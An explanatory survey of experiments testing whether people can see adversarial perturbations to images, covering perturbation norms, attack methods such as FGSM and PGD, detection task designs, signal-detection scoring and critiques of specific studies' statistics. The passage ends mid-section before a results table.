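# Human Detection of Adversarial Image Perturbations and Agreement Between Observers

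## What an adversarial perturbation is and what it means to detect one

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a machine classifier give a wrong output. The classifier is typically a neural network that takes an image's pixel values and returns a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". The altered image often looks much like the original to a person, so writers on the subject tend to call the change imperceptible. That is a claim about human vision, and only tests on people can support it. Such tests measure the size of the change with methods from machine learning, and measure how well people detect it with methods from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive.

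### How a perturbation is made and measured

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered in this way. They treated the attack as an optimisation problem of finding the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier assign a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. Across 64 examples made for AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about 1.7 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image. They called such changes imperceptible and printed examples.

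In most later work, the attacker instead fixes the largest change allowed, the perturbation bound ε, and searches within it for the change that most raises the classifier's error. The gradient of that error shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the gradient to change all pixels at once in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a later method, takes many smaller steps and brings the result back inside the bound after each.

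Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed a reason why tiny changes are enough. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the unfavourable direction changes the output by εmn. This total grows with n even though each input moves by only ε, and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs.

A bound presupposes some definition of size. A norm provides it by turning the whole list of pixel changes into one number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual choices, of which two matter most here:

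- L∞ is the largest change to any single value: max(|x₁ − x′₁|, …, |xₙ − x′ₙ|).
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of ε = 8/255 under L∞ lets each value change by up to 8 grey levels. A value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. On the 0 to 1 scale, the same bound is about 0.031, or 3% of the range. Papers write it as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, and readers can misread a number given without its scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 for their demonstration on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and equated it with the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion of the pixel values. A reader who assumed the 0 to 1 scale would get 1.8 grey levels instead of one.

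The two norms allow quite different changes to an image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attack, sets bounds of 8/255 under L∞ and 0.5 under L2 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images with 3,072 values each. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the L2 bound. The L2 bound does, however, allow a single value to change by about 127 grey levels if all the others stay the same.

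Some perturbations are also too small to display. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that 8-bit images discard anything finer than 1/255 of the dynamic range. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), which attacked systems that locate people's limbs in photographs, left perturbations below one grey level out of its viewing test because the display would round them away. Failure to see such a perturbation is not evidence about human vision, because the perturbation is absent from the picture on the screen.

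Researchers use norms largely for convenience, even though the concern is what people see. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured distance with a pixel norm. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give a counterexample to the assumption that norms match perception. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, but for most images the change is large under any of these norms.

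The customary bounds do not come from tests of visibility either. Croce and colleagues took theirs from earlier literature, which had chosen them so that an image's true label stays the same. Their L∞ bound for ImageNet is 4/255, while *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026), a paper on automated detection, describes a bound four times as large, 16/255, as standard.

### Four questions inside one word

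A perturbation can preserve an image's true label and still be visible, because a person can name a picture correctly while seeing plainly that something is wrong with it. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed handwritten digits by 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 64 grey levels, and remarked that people read such digits without difficulty. A change that large is clearly visible. The term "imperceptible" covers at least four separate questions, and a perturbation can pass on one and fail on another.

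*Can the observer see a difference from the original?* Here the observer, the person judging, has both the clean image and the perturbed image. Gilmer and colleagues reserve the word "indistinguishable" for this case because it implies a comparison with the original. They also allow for degrees, expressed as the probability that the observer can tell the two images apart.

*Can the observer tell from one image that someone altered it?* Without the original, the observer has only a general sense of what unaltered photographs look like, and may miss a slight shift in colour that would stand out beside the original. Gilmer and colleagues' nearest category is the "non-suspicious" input, which only has to look real. *SoK* (2024) puts their categories into mathematical form but loses the distinction between judging an image alone and comparing it with the original. It models the human judge as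 a function that takes an image and returns 0 or 1, so the judge has no original to compare with, even when the category is indistinguishability.

One measure is whether an observer can still name the content correctly, even after noticing the change. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirated boxing match that is cropped or re-filmed to evade an automatic copyright filter. Viewers notice the tampering but do not mind as long as they can follow the fight.

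Gilmer and colleagues note that detection depends on how long people look and whether they have any motive to hunt for differences. Most tests give them that motive. In a survey of 330 people reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants saw labelled examples of clean and perturbed images before they began. For *SCOOTER*, a framework for running such studies online, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) wrote recruitment texts that avoid priming people, but even their participants read an explanation of common image modifications and had to spot the modified picture in at least five of six pairs before starting. To test whether people notice perturbations without a warning, researchers would have to give them a different task and ask afterwards whether anything had looked odd. Each participant could be tested this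 way only once, because the question is itself a warning.

The four questions are not quite independent. Someone who cannot find a difference with the original alongside is unlikely to find one without it, but someone who notices nothing in a single image might still see a difference when comparing it with the original. The definition of an adversarial example does not depend on the answer to any of the four. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) calls it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples must be imperceptible, because nobody could then make one that changes what a person sees.

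Some attacks, called "unrestricted", set no limit on the perturbation's norm. They recolour objects, change textures or use an image generator to remake much of the picture. Observers have judged such images too, but those results concern large changes meant to look natural, so they cannot replace evidence about small perturbations.

### What observers are asked to do

In a *yes/no task*, the observer sees one image and says whether it was altered. The task has no fixed guessing rate, because someone who cannot see the perturbation may say "yes" to a tenth of the images or to most of them, depending on temperament and instructions. The relevant baseline is therefore how often that person says "yes" to clean images. Percent correct can be very misleading. The survey of 330 people, for example, used ten pictures in five versions each, one clean and four perturbed, so an observer who answered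 "perturbed" every time would have been right 80% of the time.

A *same–different task* shows two images and asks whether they are identical. As in a yes–no task, observers may favor one answer, here "different", so some pairs must be identical. Otherwise, an observer who habitually answers "different" can score as well as one who sees the differences.

*Forced choice* removes much of the problem by making the observer pick one of several images or answers. With m equally likely options, guessing succeeds 1/m of the time, which is 50% for two options and 25% for four. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) paired real photographs with recoloured or retextured ones, and a score of 0.5 meant that people could not tell which was which. In a naming task with ten categories, the guessing rate is 10%, but people can score below that if they are allowed to decline to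 answer instead of guessing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a ten-category design with a "cannot tell" button for this purpose. The design also includes images with random noise of the same L2 size as the adversarial perturbation, to separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from the effect of any change that large.

In a *rating task*, the observer gives a grade, and there is no guessing rate. In the pose-estimation study, observers saw the original and altered images side by side and chose from three grades: no perceptible difference, a perceptible but not annoying difference, and an annoying difference. Fazlija and colleagues showed one image at a time and used a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". For this scale, the baseline is the average grade the same observers give to clean images.

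### Scoring the answers

A yes/no test has two possible truths and two possible answers, which makes four outcomes. Suppose an observer judges 50 perturbed and 50 clean images, with these invented results:

| | Answer: "perturbed" | Answer: "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| **Perturbed image** | 35 (hits) | 15 (misses) |
| **Clean image** | 10 (false alarms) | 40 (correct rejections) |

Sensitivity is the share of perturbed images that the observer calls perturbed, here 35/50 = 0.70. Specificity is the share of clean images that the observer calls clean, 40/50 = 0.80, and one minus specificity is the false-alarm rate, 0.20. Youden's index combines them:

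J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.70 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.50

J is 0 when the observer calls perturbed and clean images "perturbed" at the same rate, so the answers carry no information about which images are perturbed. J is 1 when the observer classifies every image correctly.

Signal detection theory goes further and separates what observers can see from how readily they say "yes". In its simplest version every image produces some amount of inner evidence for tampering. The amount varies from image to image along a bell curve, and perturbed images have a curve of the same width shifted upwards. The observer says "perturbed" whenever the evidence exceeds a personal cut-off, the criterion. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a study of what people take in without noticing, explains, observers can move their criterion to suit the rewards and penalties at stake. The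 distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with z(0.5) = 0. Many papers use the equivalent formula d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). For the observer in the table, d′ ≈ 0.52 + 0.84 ≈ 1.37, where the sum is calculated from the unrounded values.

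A more suspicious observer might catch 45 of the 50 perturbed images but correctly identify only 27 of the 50 clean ones. Sensitivity rises to 0.90, specificity drops to 0.54, and d′ is 1.38, practically unchanged. The two observers tell perturbed images from clean ones about equally well but use different criteria. J falls from 0.50 to 0.44, so it depends partly on the criterion. Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, an observer with no false alarms has no finite d′. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of mental imagery, uses one of several conventional corrections, adding half a count to the affected cell.

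Unlike these figures, which compare an observer's answers with the truth, kappa (κ) measures how much observers agree with one another beyond what their overall rates of "yes" would produce by chance.

### Reading a threshold off a curve

A detection threshold is the perturbation strength at which detection reaches a stated level. To find one, experimenters run the test at several strengths, plot the share of "yes" or correct answers against strength, and fit an S-shaped curve. *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research* gives the usual form:

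ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

Here x is the perturbation strength and ψ(x) is the expected share of "yes" or correct answers. F rises from 0 to 1 and represents the underlying ability to detect the perturbation. The floor γ is the guessing rate, which is 1/m in forced choice and the false-alarm rate in a yes/no task. λ accounts for lapses of attention when the perturbation is strong enough for anyone to see. The threshold is the value of x at which the fitted curve crosses the chosen level.

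That level is a convention. With two options, experimenters often use 75% correct, halfway between guessing (50%) and a perfect score. *ASTEROID*, a clinical test of depth vision, also uses 75% but has four options, so guessing gives 25% and, if there are no lapses, 75% is two-thirds of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

Suppose F is a logistic curve that reaches one half at 4 grey levels and has a scale of 1 grey level, and there are no lapses. This same curve gives a 75% threshold of 4.0 grey levels with two options and 4.7 with four. In a yes/no task with the threshold set at 50% "yes", it gives 3.5 for an observer with a false-alarm rate of 20% and 2.4 for one with a rate of 40%. A threshold in grey levels therefore means little without the task, the percentage that defines it and, for yes/no answers, the false-alarm rate.

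## Tests in which observers compare the perturbed image with the original

Other things being equal, observers detect a perturbation most easily when they can compare the image with its original. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, observers judged single images without the originals, at L∞ bounds from 1/255 to 8/255.

People comparing two identical images sometimes report differences. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), observers called 4.1% of identical pairs "different". The study tested several kinds of attack, including L∞ and L2, at three bounds each, and measured visibility as the share of altered pairs called "different". Given the error rate on identical pairs, a score of 5% for altered pairs would be almost no evidence of detection. For this task, Youden's index is the share of altered pairs called "different" minus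 the share of identical pairs called "different".

### Brief flashes at a very small ε

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) designed image perturbations to change the firing of neurons in monkeys rather than the output of a classifier. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, fitted a neural network to the recordings and ran PGD on that network. To test whether people could see the changes to the images, they gave a same–different task to 50 online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

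In each trial, a worker saw two images for 100 milliseconds each, separated by 100 milliseconds of plain grey, and then had up to ten seconds to say whether they were completely identical. Each perturbed image was used in four types of pair: clean–perturbed, perturbed–clean, clean–clean and perturbed–perturbed. Half the pairs were therefore identical, and a worker who always gave the same answer would score 50%.

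At an L2 bound of ε = 1, on the 0 to 1 scale, the workers scored 51%. With equal numbers of altered and identical pairs, that is a Youden's index of 2 × 0.51 − 1 = 0.02. Guo and colleagues do not give the false-alarm rate separately, so the workers may have called 12% of altered pairs and 10% of identical pairs different, or 52% and 50%. Either combination gives 51% correct. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because about one trial in ten showed two different photographs, and the workers got 97.4% of those right.

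The perturbation was very small, however. Turning one pixel from black to white gives an L2 distance of √3, or 1.73, which is already more than ε = 1. Guo and colleagues' conversions between norms imply that the images were 224 × 224 pixels. A perturbation of ε = 1 spread evenly over an image of that size would change each value by 0.66 of a grey level, less than an 8-bit screen can show. Real perturbations are uneven, so some values change by a full level or more. The monkeys' neurons did respond at ε = 1, so the perturbation evidently reached the screen, though rounding may have removed part of it.

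The workers also judged stronger perturbations, but the appendix describing the experiment gives accuracy only for ε = 1. That single point is near the bottom of the detection curve and does not establish a threshold. Guo and colleagues describe the perturbations used in an earlier monkey study, with L2 sizes between 21.4 and 43, as clearly visible to humans, but they did not test this.

The result also does not cover careful inspection. A tenth of a second is too short to move the eyes from one part of a picture to another, so the workers were comparing two glimpses from memory.

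### Smooth and busy regions

In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2020), Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues showed each of 80 ImageNet photographs beside an identical copy, beside a version altered by a standard attack, and beside a version in which they had confined the attack to busy parts of the picture. All 35 participants judged all 240 pairs. They saw each pair for five seconds and could take as long as they liked to answer.

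The standard attack was the basic iterative method (2016), which repeats the FGSM step many times. Each step moved every colour value by 0.004 on the 0 to 1 scale, about one grey level, until the classifier Inception v3 gave a chosen wrong label with 99% certainty. The nominal bound, ε = 1.0, covered the whole range from black to white, so it did not limit the perturbation. The required certainty determined the size of each perturbation instead, and the researchers do not report the final sizes under any norm.

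For the second attack they multiplied each step by a mask, which they built from the local entropy around each pixel:

S = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the neighbouring pixels that have a given grey value. A patch of even sky contains few grey values and has an entropy near zero, while fur or foliage contains many and has a high entropy. The attack changed only the pixels where S exceeded 4.2. An attack restricted in this way needs more steps to fool the classifier and makes larger changes to the pixels it can still alter.

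On average, participants called the standard attack's pairs different more than half the time and the masked attack's pairs less than half the time. They hardly ever called identical pairs different. Göpfert and colleagues plot these shares without printing the exact figures, but they report a very large standardised difference (Cohen's d of about 2.29). Their test therefore refutes the general claim that such attacks are imperceptible, at least for attacks that aim at high certainty.

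They conclude that people do not perceive the masked images as different from the originals, but their own statistics contradict this. Participants called the masked pairs identical significantly less often than they did the truly identical pairs. The paper emphasizes that the masked attack stayed on the favourable side of 50%, but 50% is the wrong benchmark for this task. If observers almost never report a difference between identical images, a perturbation that they detect in, say, 30% of pairs is far from invisible.

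The mask also both moved the perturbation into busy regions and reduced the area it covered. The study had no control with an equally small mask over smooth regions, which would have separated the two effects. Texture does appear to matter in the enlarged examples, where the standard attack leaves visible patterns in flat areas and the masked one leaves fainter traces around strong edges. These traces probably appear because a patch that straddles an edge between two plain surfaces contains enough grey values to pass the cut-off, even though the surfaces themselves cannot hide the perturbation.

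The most likely cause is *contrast masking*, in which a strong pattern makes a faint one harder to see, especially if the two have similar spacing and orientation. A perturbation of 8 grey levels is the most conspicuous pattern in a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels differ by one or two levels, but it only slightly alters the existing variation in fur, where neighbours differ by 30 or 40. L∞ is the same in both places, and so is L2 if the number of altered pixels is the same.

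Göpfert and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on attention. They argue that the eyes jump between places of interest, and that a perturbation stays hidden as long as it does not make a dull place interesting. They did not record eye movements, so their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be true.

Visibility also depends on the perturbation's *spatial frequency*, the number of light–dark cycles per degree of visual angle. People see contrast best at a few cycles per degree and need much more of it to see very fine patterns. In a 224-pixel image that spans 8 degrees, a perturbation that changes sign from each pixel to the next has 14 cycles per degree. With the same ε but blocks four pixels wide, it has 3.5 cycles per degree and is much easier to see. Enlarging the picture fourfold has the same effect. A threshold in grey levels therefore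 holds only for one display size and viewing distance. Online studies can rarely control these, and Guo and colleagues had to assume typical monitors and distances.

### A separate threshold for each direction of change

If visibility depends on where a change falls and how it is arranged, a pixel norm should predict it badly. Sen and colleagues, who also surveyed the literature's reasons for using norms, tested this prediction. They reported the experiment first in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) and again in 2020. Both papers used the same participants, so they count as one piece of evidence.

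Each perturbation was a fixed pattern v with an adjustable strength a, so the displayed image was x = x₀ + av, where x₀ is the original. Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to raise a one step at a time. They submitted the image once it looked just noticeably different, and could return to the original at any time. Each photograph had ten patterns. Two came from the attacks FGSM (2014) and PGD (2017). The other eight were artificial and changed anywhere from a single red value to all 268,203 values in the image.

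On the panda, observers noticed the FGSM perturbation at an L∞ size of 4 grey levels, half the usual bound of 8. On the cat, a change to a central rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels went unnoticed up to a median of 35 levels, and Inception v3 classified the cat as a lynx at 20 levels or more. A bound of 8 therefore allows a visible attack on the panda and excludes an effective, unnoticed one on the cat. Moving the bound in either direction would make one of these two errors more common.

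No other pixel norm would repair this, and Sen and colleagues have an elegant demonstration. If a pattern changes s values by the same amount a, its size under the norm with exponent p is

‖x − x₀‖ₚ = a · s^(1/p)

Two patterns with equal s and equal a therefore have the same norm for every p, even if people notice one more easily than the other. On the cat photograph, the researchers changed 288 red values, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. The median observer noticed the scattered change at 62 grey levels and the one around the eyes at 37. Sen and colleagues suspect that people look at the eyes first. However, the values around the eyes were also close together, and a compact patch may be easier to see than isolated dots anywhere in the image.

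In a test with an actual attack, PGD, observers noticed the perturbation to the macaw image at a median L2 distance of 1,049 on the 0 to 255 scale, but noticed a change to the whole image only at 4,402. These distances correspond to root-mean-square changes of 2.0 and 8.5 grey levels per colour value. The whole-image change lightened dark values and darkened light ones. It followed the picture's own light and dark areas and mostly reduced the contrast, whereas PGD added a new texture. By the same measure, the ε = 1 used by Guo and colleagues amounts to 0.66 of a grey level per value, about a third of the 2.0 at which observers noticed PGD here.

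For each distance measure, Sen and colleagues found the distance at which people first noticed a change for each of ten patterns, then divided the largest by the smallest. A measure that matched human perception perfectly would give a ratio of 1. With median thresholds, L∞ gives about 14 for all three photographs, L2 between 90 and 143, and the norm with exponent 3 between 11 and 18. The ratios are higher for measures designed or borrowed to do better. The structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and local structure, gives values above 11,000, and distances between the classifier's internal representations give between 355 and 854.

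These ratios depend heavily on the patterns chosen. Some were extreme. For example, about half the participants could not find the change to a single red value even at the maximum of 128 steps. The median calculation excludes those failures and so understates the true range. Patterns closer to ordinary attacks would presumably give a narrower range. The researchers cite the small number of photographs as a limitation.

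The thresholds also depend on each participant's criterion, because participants decided for themselves when a difference was "just noticeable". As a partial safeguard, the researchers included four extra trials in which the photograph stayed the same until step 20 and then turned very noisy. They kept only the 42 of 68 participants who responded between steps 18 and 22 every time. A response well before step 20 was a false alarm, because the image had not yet changed, but the papers do not separate early responses from late ones.

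*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* used the share of image pairs that observers called "different" to choose bounds at which the attacks were about equally visible, rather than relying on a norm to make different attacks comparable. These bounds apply to the images and viewing conditions tested, and a new attack requires another test with observers.

### The same attack under two questions

Viewing time and the wording of the question can also change the result. The clearest example involves an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of adding to their values, so it is relevant to test design but not to the visibility of a small ε. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced this attack, called stAdv. In its test, 93 online workers saw an original and its warped version side by side for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the warped image in 47.01%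 of 2,740 answers, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The paper concludes that the warped images are almost indistinguishable from natural ones.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *SSTA*, tested stAdv again to compare it with their own method. They showed just over 20 participants images made from 50 ImageNet photographs and asked whether each was the same as the clean image on the left. Participants could zoom in and had up to 100 seconds per image. They flagged more than 90% of the stAdv images as different.

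Liu and colleagues generated their own stAdv images, which may have been more strongly warped than those of 2018. The observers also answered different questions. A person can see that two pictures differ without knowing which is more realistic, so a score near 50% on realism is weak evidence that nobody saw a difference. The same applies to *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, which made large changes to colour or texture. Its 598 workers had three seconds per pair and took the recoloured picture for the real one 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3%.

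Liu and colleagues' own method warps only the most prominent object in the picture, and participants judged 88.98% of its images unmodified. The researchers also mixed identical images into the set, but their written results omit the false-alarm rate for these, which is needed to estimate how many of the remaining 11% were real detections.

### Three answers and no identical pairs

Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, studied perturbations that protect portraits. These target image generators rather than classifiers, so that a generator trained on a protected photograph produces poor pictures of the person in it. The perturbations were made with PGD under an L∞ bound. Twenty-six volunteers saw clean and perturbed portraits side by side, 30 pairs at each of three bounds, and identified the perturbed one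 by answering "first", "second" or "both images are the same". The paper gives no viewing time.

The volunteers were right 35% of the time when the perturbation size was 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. Xu and colleagues call the 35% statistically identical to chance in a task with three choices, and conclude that perturbations at 4/255 are visually indistinguishable in practice.

Every pair described in the paper consists of an original and its perturbed version, so the answer "Both images are the same" was always wrong. A volunteer who picked among the three answers at random would score one third, but people who see no difference have an obvious reason to say so, and those who did scored zero. Volunteers who saw no difference but always named an image would score 50%. The guessing rate can therefore lie anywhere between 0% and 50%, depending on how often volunteers named an image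 when they saw no difference.

This matters a good deal for the conclusion. Let s be the share of pairs in which the volunteers really saw the perturbation, and u the share of the remaining pairs in which they answered "the same". If they otherwise guessed between the two images, the share of correct answers is

s + (1 − s)(1 − u)/2

Solving for s gives very different rates of detection from the same scores:

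| L∞ bound | Correct answers | s if u = 0 | s if u = 1/3 | s if u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35% | impossible | 3% | 35% |
| 8/255 | 61% | 22% | 41% | 61% |
| 16/255 | 88% | 77% | 82% | 88% |

Xu and colleagues in effect assume the middle value, u = 1/3. If the volunteers instead said "the same" whenever they saw no difference, they detected more than a third of the perturbations at the strictest bound. A breakdown of the wrong answers could show which assumption is right. Volunteers who were only guessing would have named the clean image about as often as the perturbed one, while volunteers who said "the same" when they saw no difference would hardly ever have named the clean image. The paper reports only a combined error rate of 65%, which does not separate choices of the clean image from answers of "the same".

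Xu and colleagues also convert the answers to z-scores, but this second analysis does not settle the question. They take the negative score at 4/255, −0.39, as confirmation that people could not tell the images apart. That score is z(0.35), which restates the 35% correct rate on a scale whose zero is 50% correct. The paper therefore uses one half as its reference point here and one third elsewhere.

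The rise in detection from 35% to 88% is reliable because volunteers answered the same question as the perturbation bound increased, and it shows that perturbations of 16/255 are plainly visible in these portraits. No volunteer judged a pair of identical images, so the study provides neither a usable guessing rate nor a specificity for 4/255. Including 30 identical pairs would have made it possible to estimate the false-alarm rate.

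## Tests in which observers see one image without the original

People who encounter a perturbed image in ordinary use rarely have the original to compare it with, so researchers have tested lay observers with single images, including photographs of birds, small benchmark images and faces. Reported detection rates for similar values of ε differ widely, partly because observers had seen different things beforehand and partly because researchers counted answers differently.

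### Birds at four strengths

The 330-person survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* covers the customary perturbation bounds most directly. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, showed them 50 pictures one at a time, and asked whether each was perturbed. The pictures were ten bird photographs, each shown in a clean version and in four versions perturbed under L∞ bounds of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The photographs were 224 × 224 pixels and came from a pool of 1,000, with five for each of 200 species. The survey had two forms, one using perturbations computed against the classifier ResNet50 and the other using perturbations computed against DenseNet121. The researchers do not name the attack used to make the survey images, though they tested their classifiers with AutoAttack,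 a 2020 package of four attacks.

Participants answered "perturbed" more than half the time at 4/255 and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. They did poorly at the two smaller bounds, and the paper's introduction contains the stronger claim that people almost always miss minimal perturbations. The rates for all five versions, including the clean one, appear only in a plot without printed values. The text therefore gives lower limits for sensitivity at 4/255 and 8/255 but no specificity, so readers cannot calculate Youden's index from it.

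Participants had little reason to call clean images perturbed more often than images altered by a single grey level, so the false-alarm rate is probably no higher than the rate of "perturbed" answers at 1/255. If "almost always" means that people missed at least 80% of those images, the false-alarm rate is at most 20%, and J is at least 0.3 at 4/255 and 0.6 at 8/255. On that reading, participants did see the perturbation at both bounds, but the estimate depends on how the phrase "almost always" in the introduction is interpreted.

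Four fifths of the pictures were perturbed, which may have distorted the detection rates for the faint perturbations. Suppose a participant could rank all 50 pictures perfectly by perturbation strength but assumed that only about half were perturbed. If they answered "perturbed" 25 times, they would choose all 20 pictures at 4/255 and 8/255, five of the ten at 2/255, and none at 1/255. They would appear unable to detect perturbations at 1/255, even though they could distinguish those pictures from the unperturbed ones.

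The design also helped participants somewhat. Each participant saw every bird five times among the 50 pictures, once in its clean version, so someone who remembered a smoother sky behind the same bird could compare the two versions. Showing each participant only one version of each bird would have prevented this.

### What examples teach an observer

Before starting, participants saw a clean image next to one perturbed at 8/255, then another clean image next to one perturbed at 1/255, to show that the task could be hard. Such examples can change the results.

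Examples of perturbed images teach the observer what the perturbation looks like. Someone who has seen the grain that an attack leaves in a plain background knows where to look for it, while someone who hasn't seen an example has to consider every way a photograph can look odd. This learning helps the observer tell perturbed images from clean ones, which raises d′.

Examples also shift the observer's criterion for answering "perturbed", a shift that leaves d′ unchanged. An observer who has seen only a heavily perturbed image may take it as the standard and call anything fainter clean. The example at 1/255 has the opposite effect. It shows that a picture that looks clean may be perturbed, which gives a suspicious participant a reason to answer "perturbed" without seeing anything wrong.

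To measure these effects, researchers would need a second group who judged the same pictures without examples. The bird survey had no such group, so its rates describe people who had just learned what to look for. This limits the support for the researchers' argument that even untrained operators could identify the cause of most classifier failures at 8/255, and that smaller perturbations are therefore more dangerous. The participants had received a short training and knew that some of the pictures were perturbed, while an operator who is busy with something else has neither advantage.

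### Clean references, or none

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) varied what observers could compare an image with. They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who retested the warping attack stAdv. They collected 1,526 completed questionnaires from senior and graduate computer-science students at three institutions. Each questionnaire contained 20 images or pairs of images, drawn from six collections and altered by one of 20 published attacks.

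In one experiment, the students saw each altered image beside its original. In another, they saw three clean images from the same collection, then judged whether each of 20 different images looked benign or suspicious. In the third, they made the same judgement without any reference images.

Ten of the 20 attacks are backdoor attacks, in which the attacker makes the classifier respond to a trigger, such as a small black-and-white square. The other ten change only the image. Nine of these, dating from 2014 to 2020, spread faint noise over the whole picture. Six of the nine, including FGSM and PGD, had an L∞ bound of 8/255.

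Liu and colleagues report how often the students flagged clean images, so it is possible to calculate J for each experiment:

| What the students could refer to | False alarms | Detection, all attacks | J | Detection, noise attacks | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 5.2% | 75.9% | 0.71 | 62.0% | 0.57 |
| Three other clean images | 12.5% | 62.2% | 0.50 | 49.4% | 0.37 |
| Nothing | 23.7% | 67.9% | 0.44 | 54–62% | 0.30–0.38 |

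The paper's summary gives a range of 49% to 61% for the noise attacks, but this covers all three experiments, and the upper end comes from the students who had the original. The paper doesn't report a separate average for noise attacks judged without any reference. That average must be above 53.7%, the rate for the least detected category in the experiment without a reference, and the summary implies that it was at most 61%.

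Students without references distinguished altered from clean images somewhat less well than students who had seen three clean ones. They flagged 5.7 percentage points more of the altered images but also 11.2 points more of the clean ones, so they were readier to call an image suspicious. J was 0.50 with references and 0.44 without them, and d′, calculated from the same pooled rates, was about 1.46 and 1.18. Liu and colleagues use the higher detection rate to reject the claim that adversarial images more easily escape novices who do not know the image collection, but their own false-alarm rates are evidence against that conclusion.

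The references helped most with images that look strange even when clean. In MNIST-M, a collection of handwritten digits pasted onto patches of photographs, students flagged 48.8% of the clean images without references and 30.3% with them. For ImageNet photographs, the false-alarm rate was below 5.5% in all three experiments. Because the rates differ so much among the six collections, J for ordinary photographs could be well above or below the pooled values in the table.

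Noise was harder to detect in ImageNet photographs than in simpler images. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the photographs' busier content, which can mask a perturbation. The way they resized the images may also be a cause. They shrank the ImageNet pictures to 200 × 200 pixels, which averages neighbouring pixels and weakens fine noise, and enlarged the small images fourfold, which makes noise easier to see.

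In the same study, L∞ size was almost uncorrelated with detection across the noise attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.05 when observers had clean references and 0.04 when they had none. For L2 size, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.70. The L∞ correlations were low partly because six of the nine attacks had the same L∞ bound. But the attack by Carlini and Wagner (2016), which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, had a slightly larger average L∞ size than those six and was much harder to see. Its root-mean-square change was about 1.9 grey levels per value, compared with 5.9 for PGD and 7.7 for FGSM.

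Students flagged 23.3% of the Carlini–Wagner images when they had the original. When they had three clean references instead, they flagged fewer, but at least 17.8%, the rate for the least detected attack. The false-alarm rate was 12.5%, so J (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) was between 0.05 and 0.11 for Carlini–Wagner, which means the students could hardly tell its images from clean ones.

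Observers also miss some large changes when they cannot see the original. One of the backdoor attacks applies an Instagram colour filter to the whole picture. Students spotted it in 98.6% of comparisons with the original, but in only 33% to 39% of single images, because a photograph with altered colours still looks like a photograph. Across all attacks, the rank correlation between detection and L2 size, which measures distance from the original, fell from 0.80 when observers saw the original to 0.57 when they saw clean references and 0.45 when they saw neither.

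### One label from eleven workers

Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, tested four attacks from 2018 and 2019 on face photographs. The attacks are "black-box", meaning that the attacker can query the recognition system but cannot see its internal workings. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk first saw an unaltered face and a face attacked at ε = 50. Each then judged ten faces, some altered and some not, by choosing "altered", "not altered" or "could not tell". Eleven workers judged each set of ten, and the researchers gave each face the label that the majority chose. The score for an attack at a given ε is the share of 100 faces with a correct majority label:

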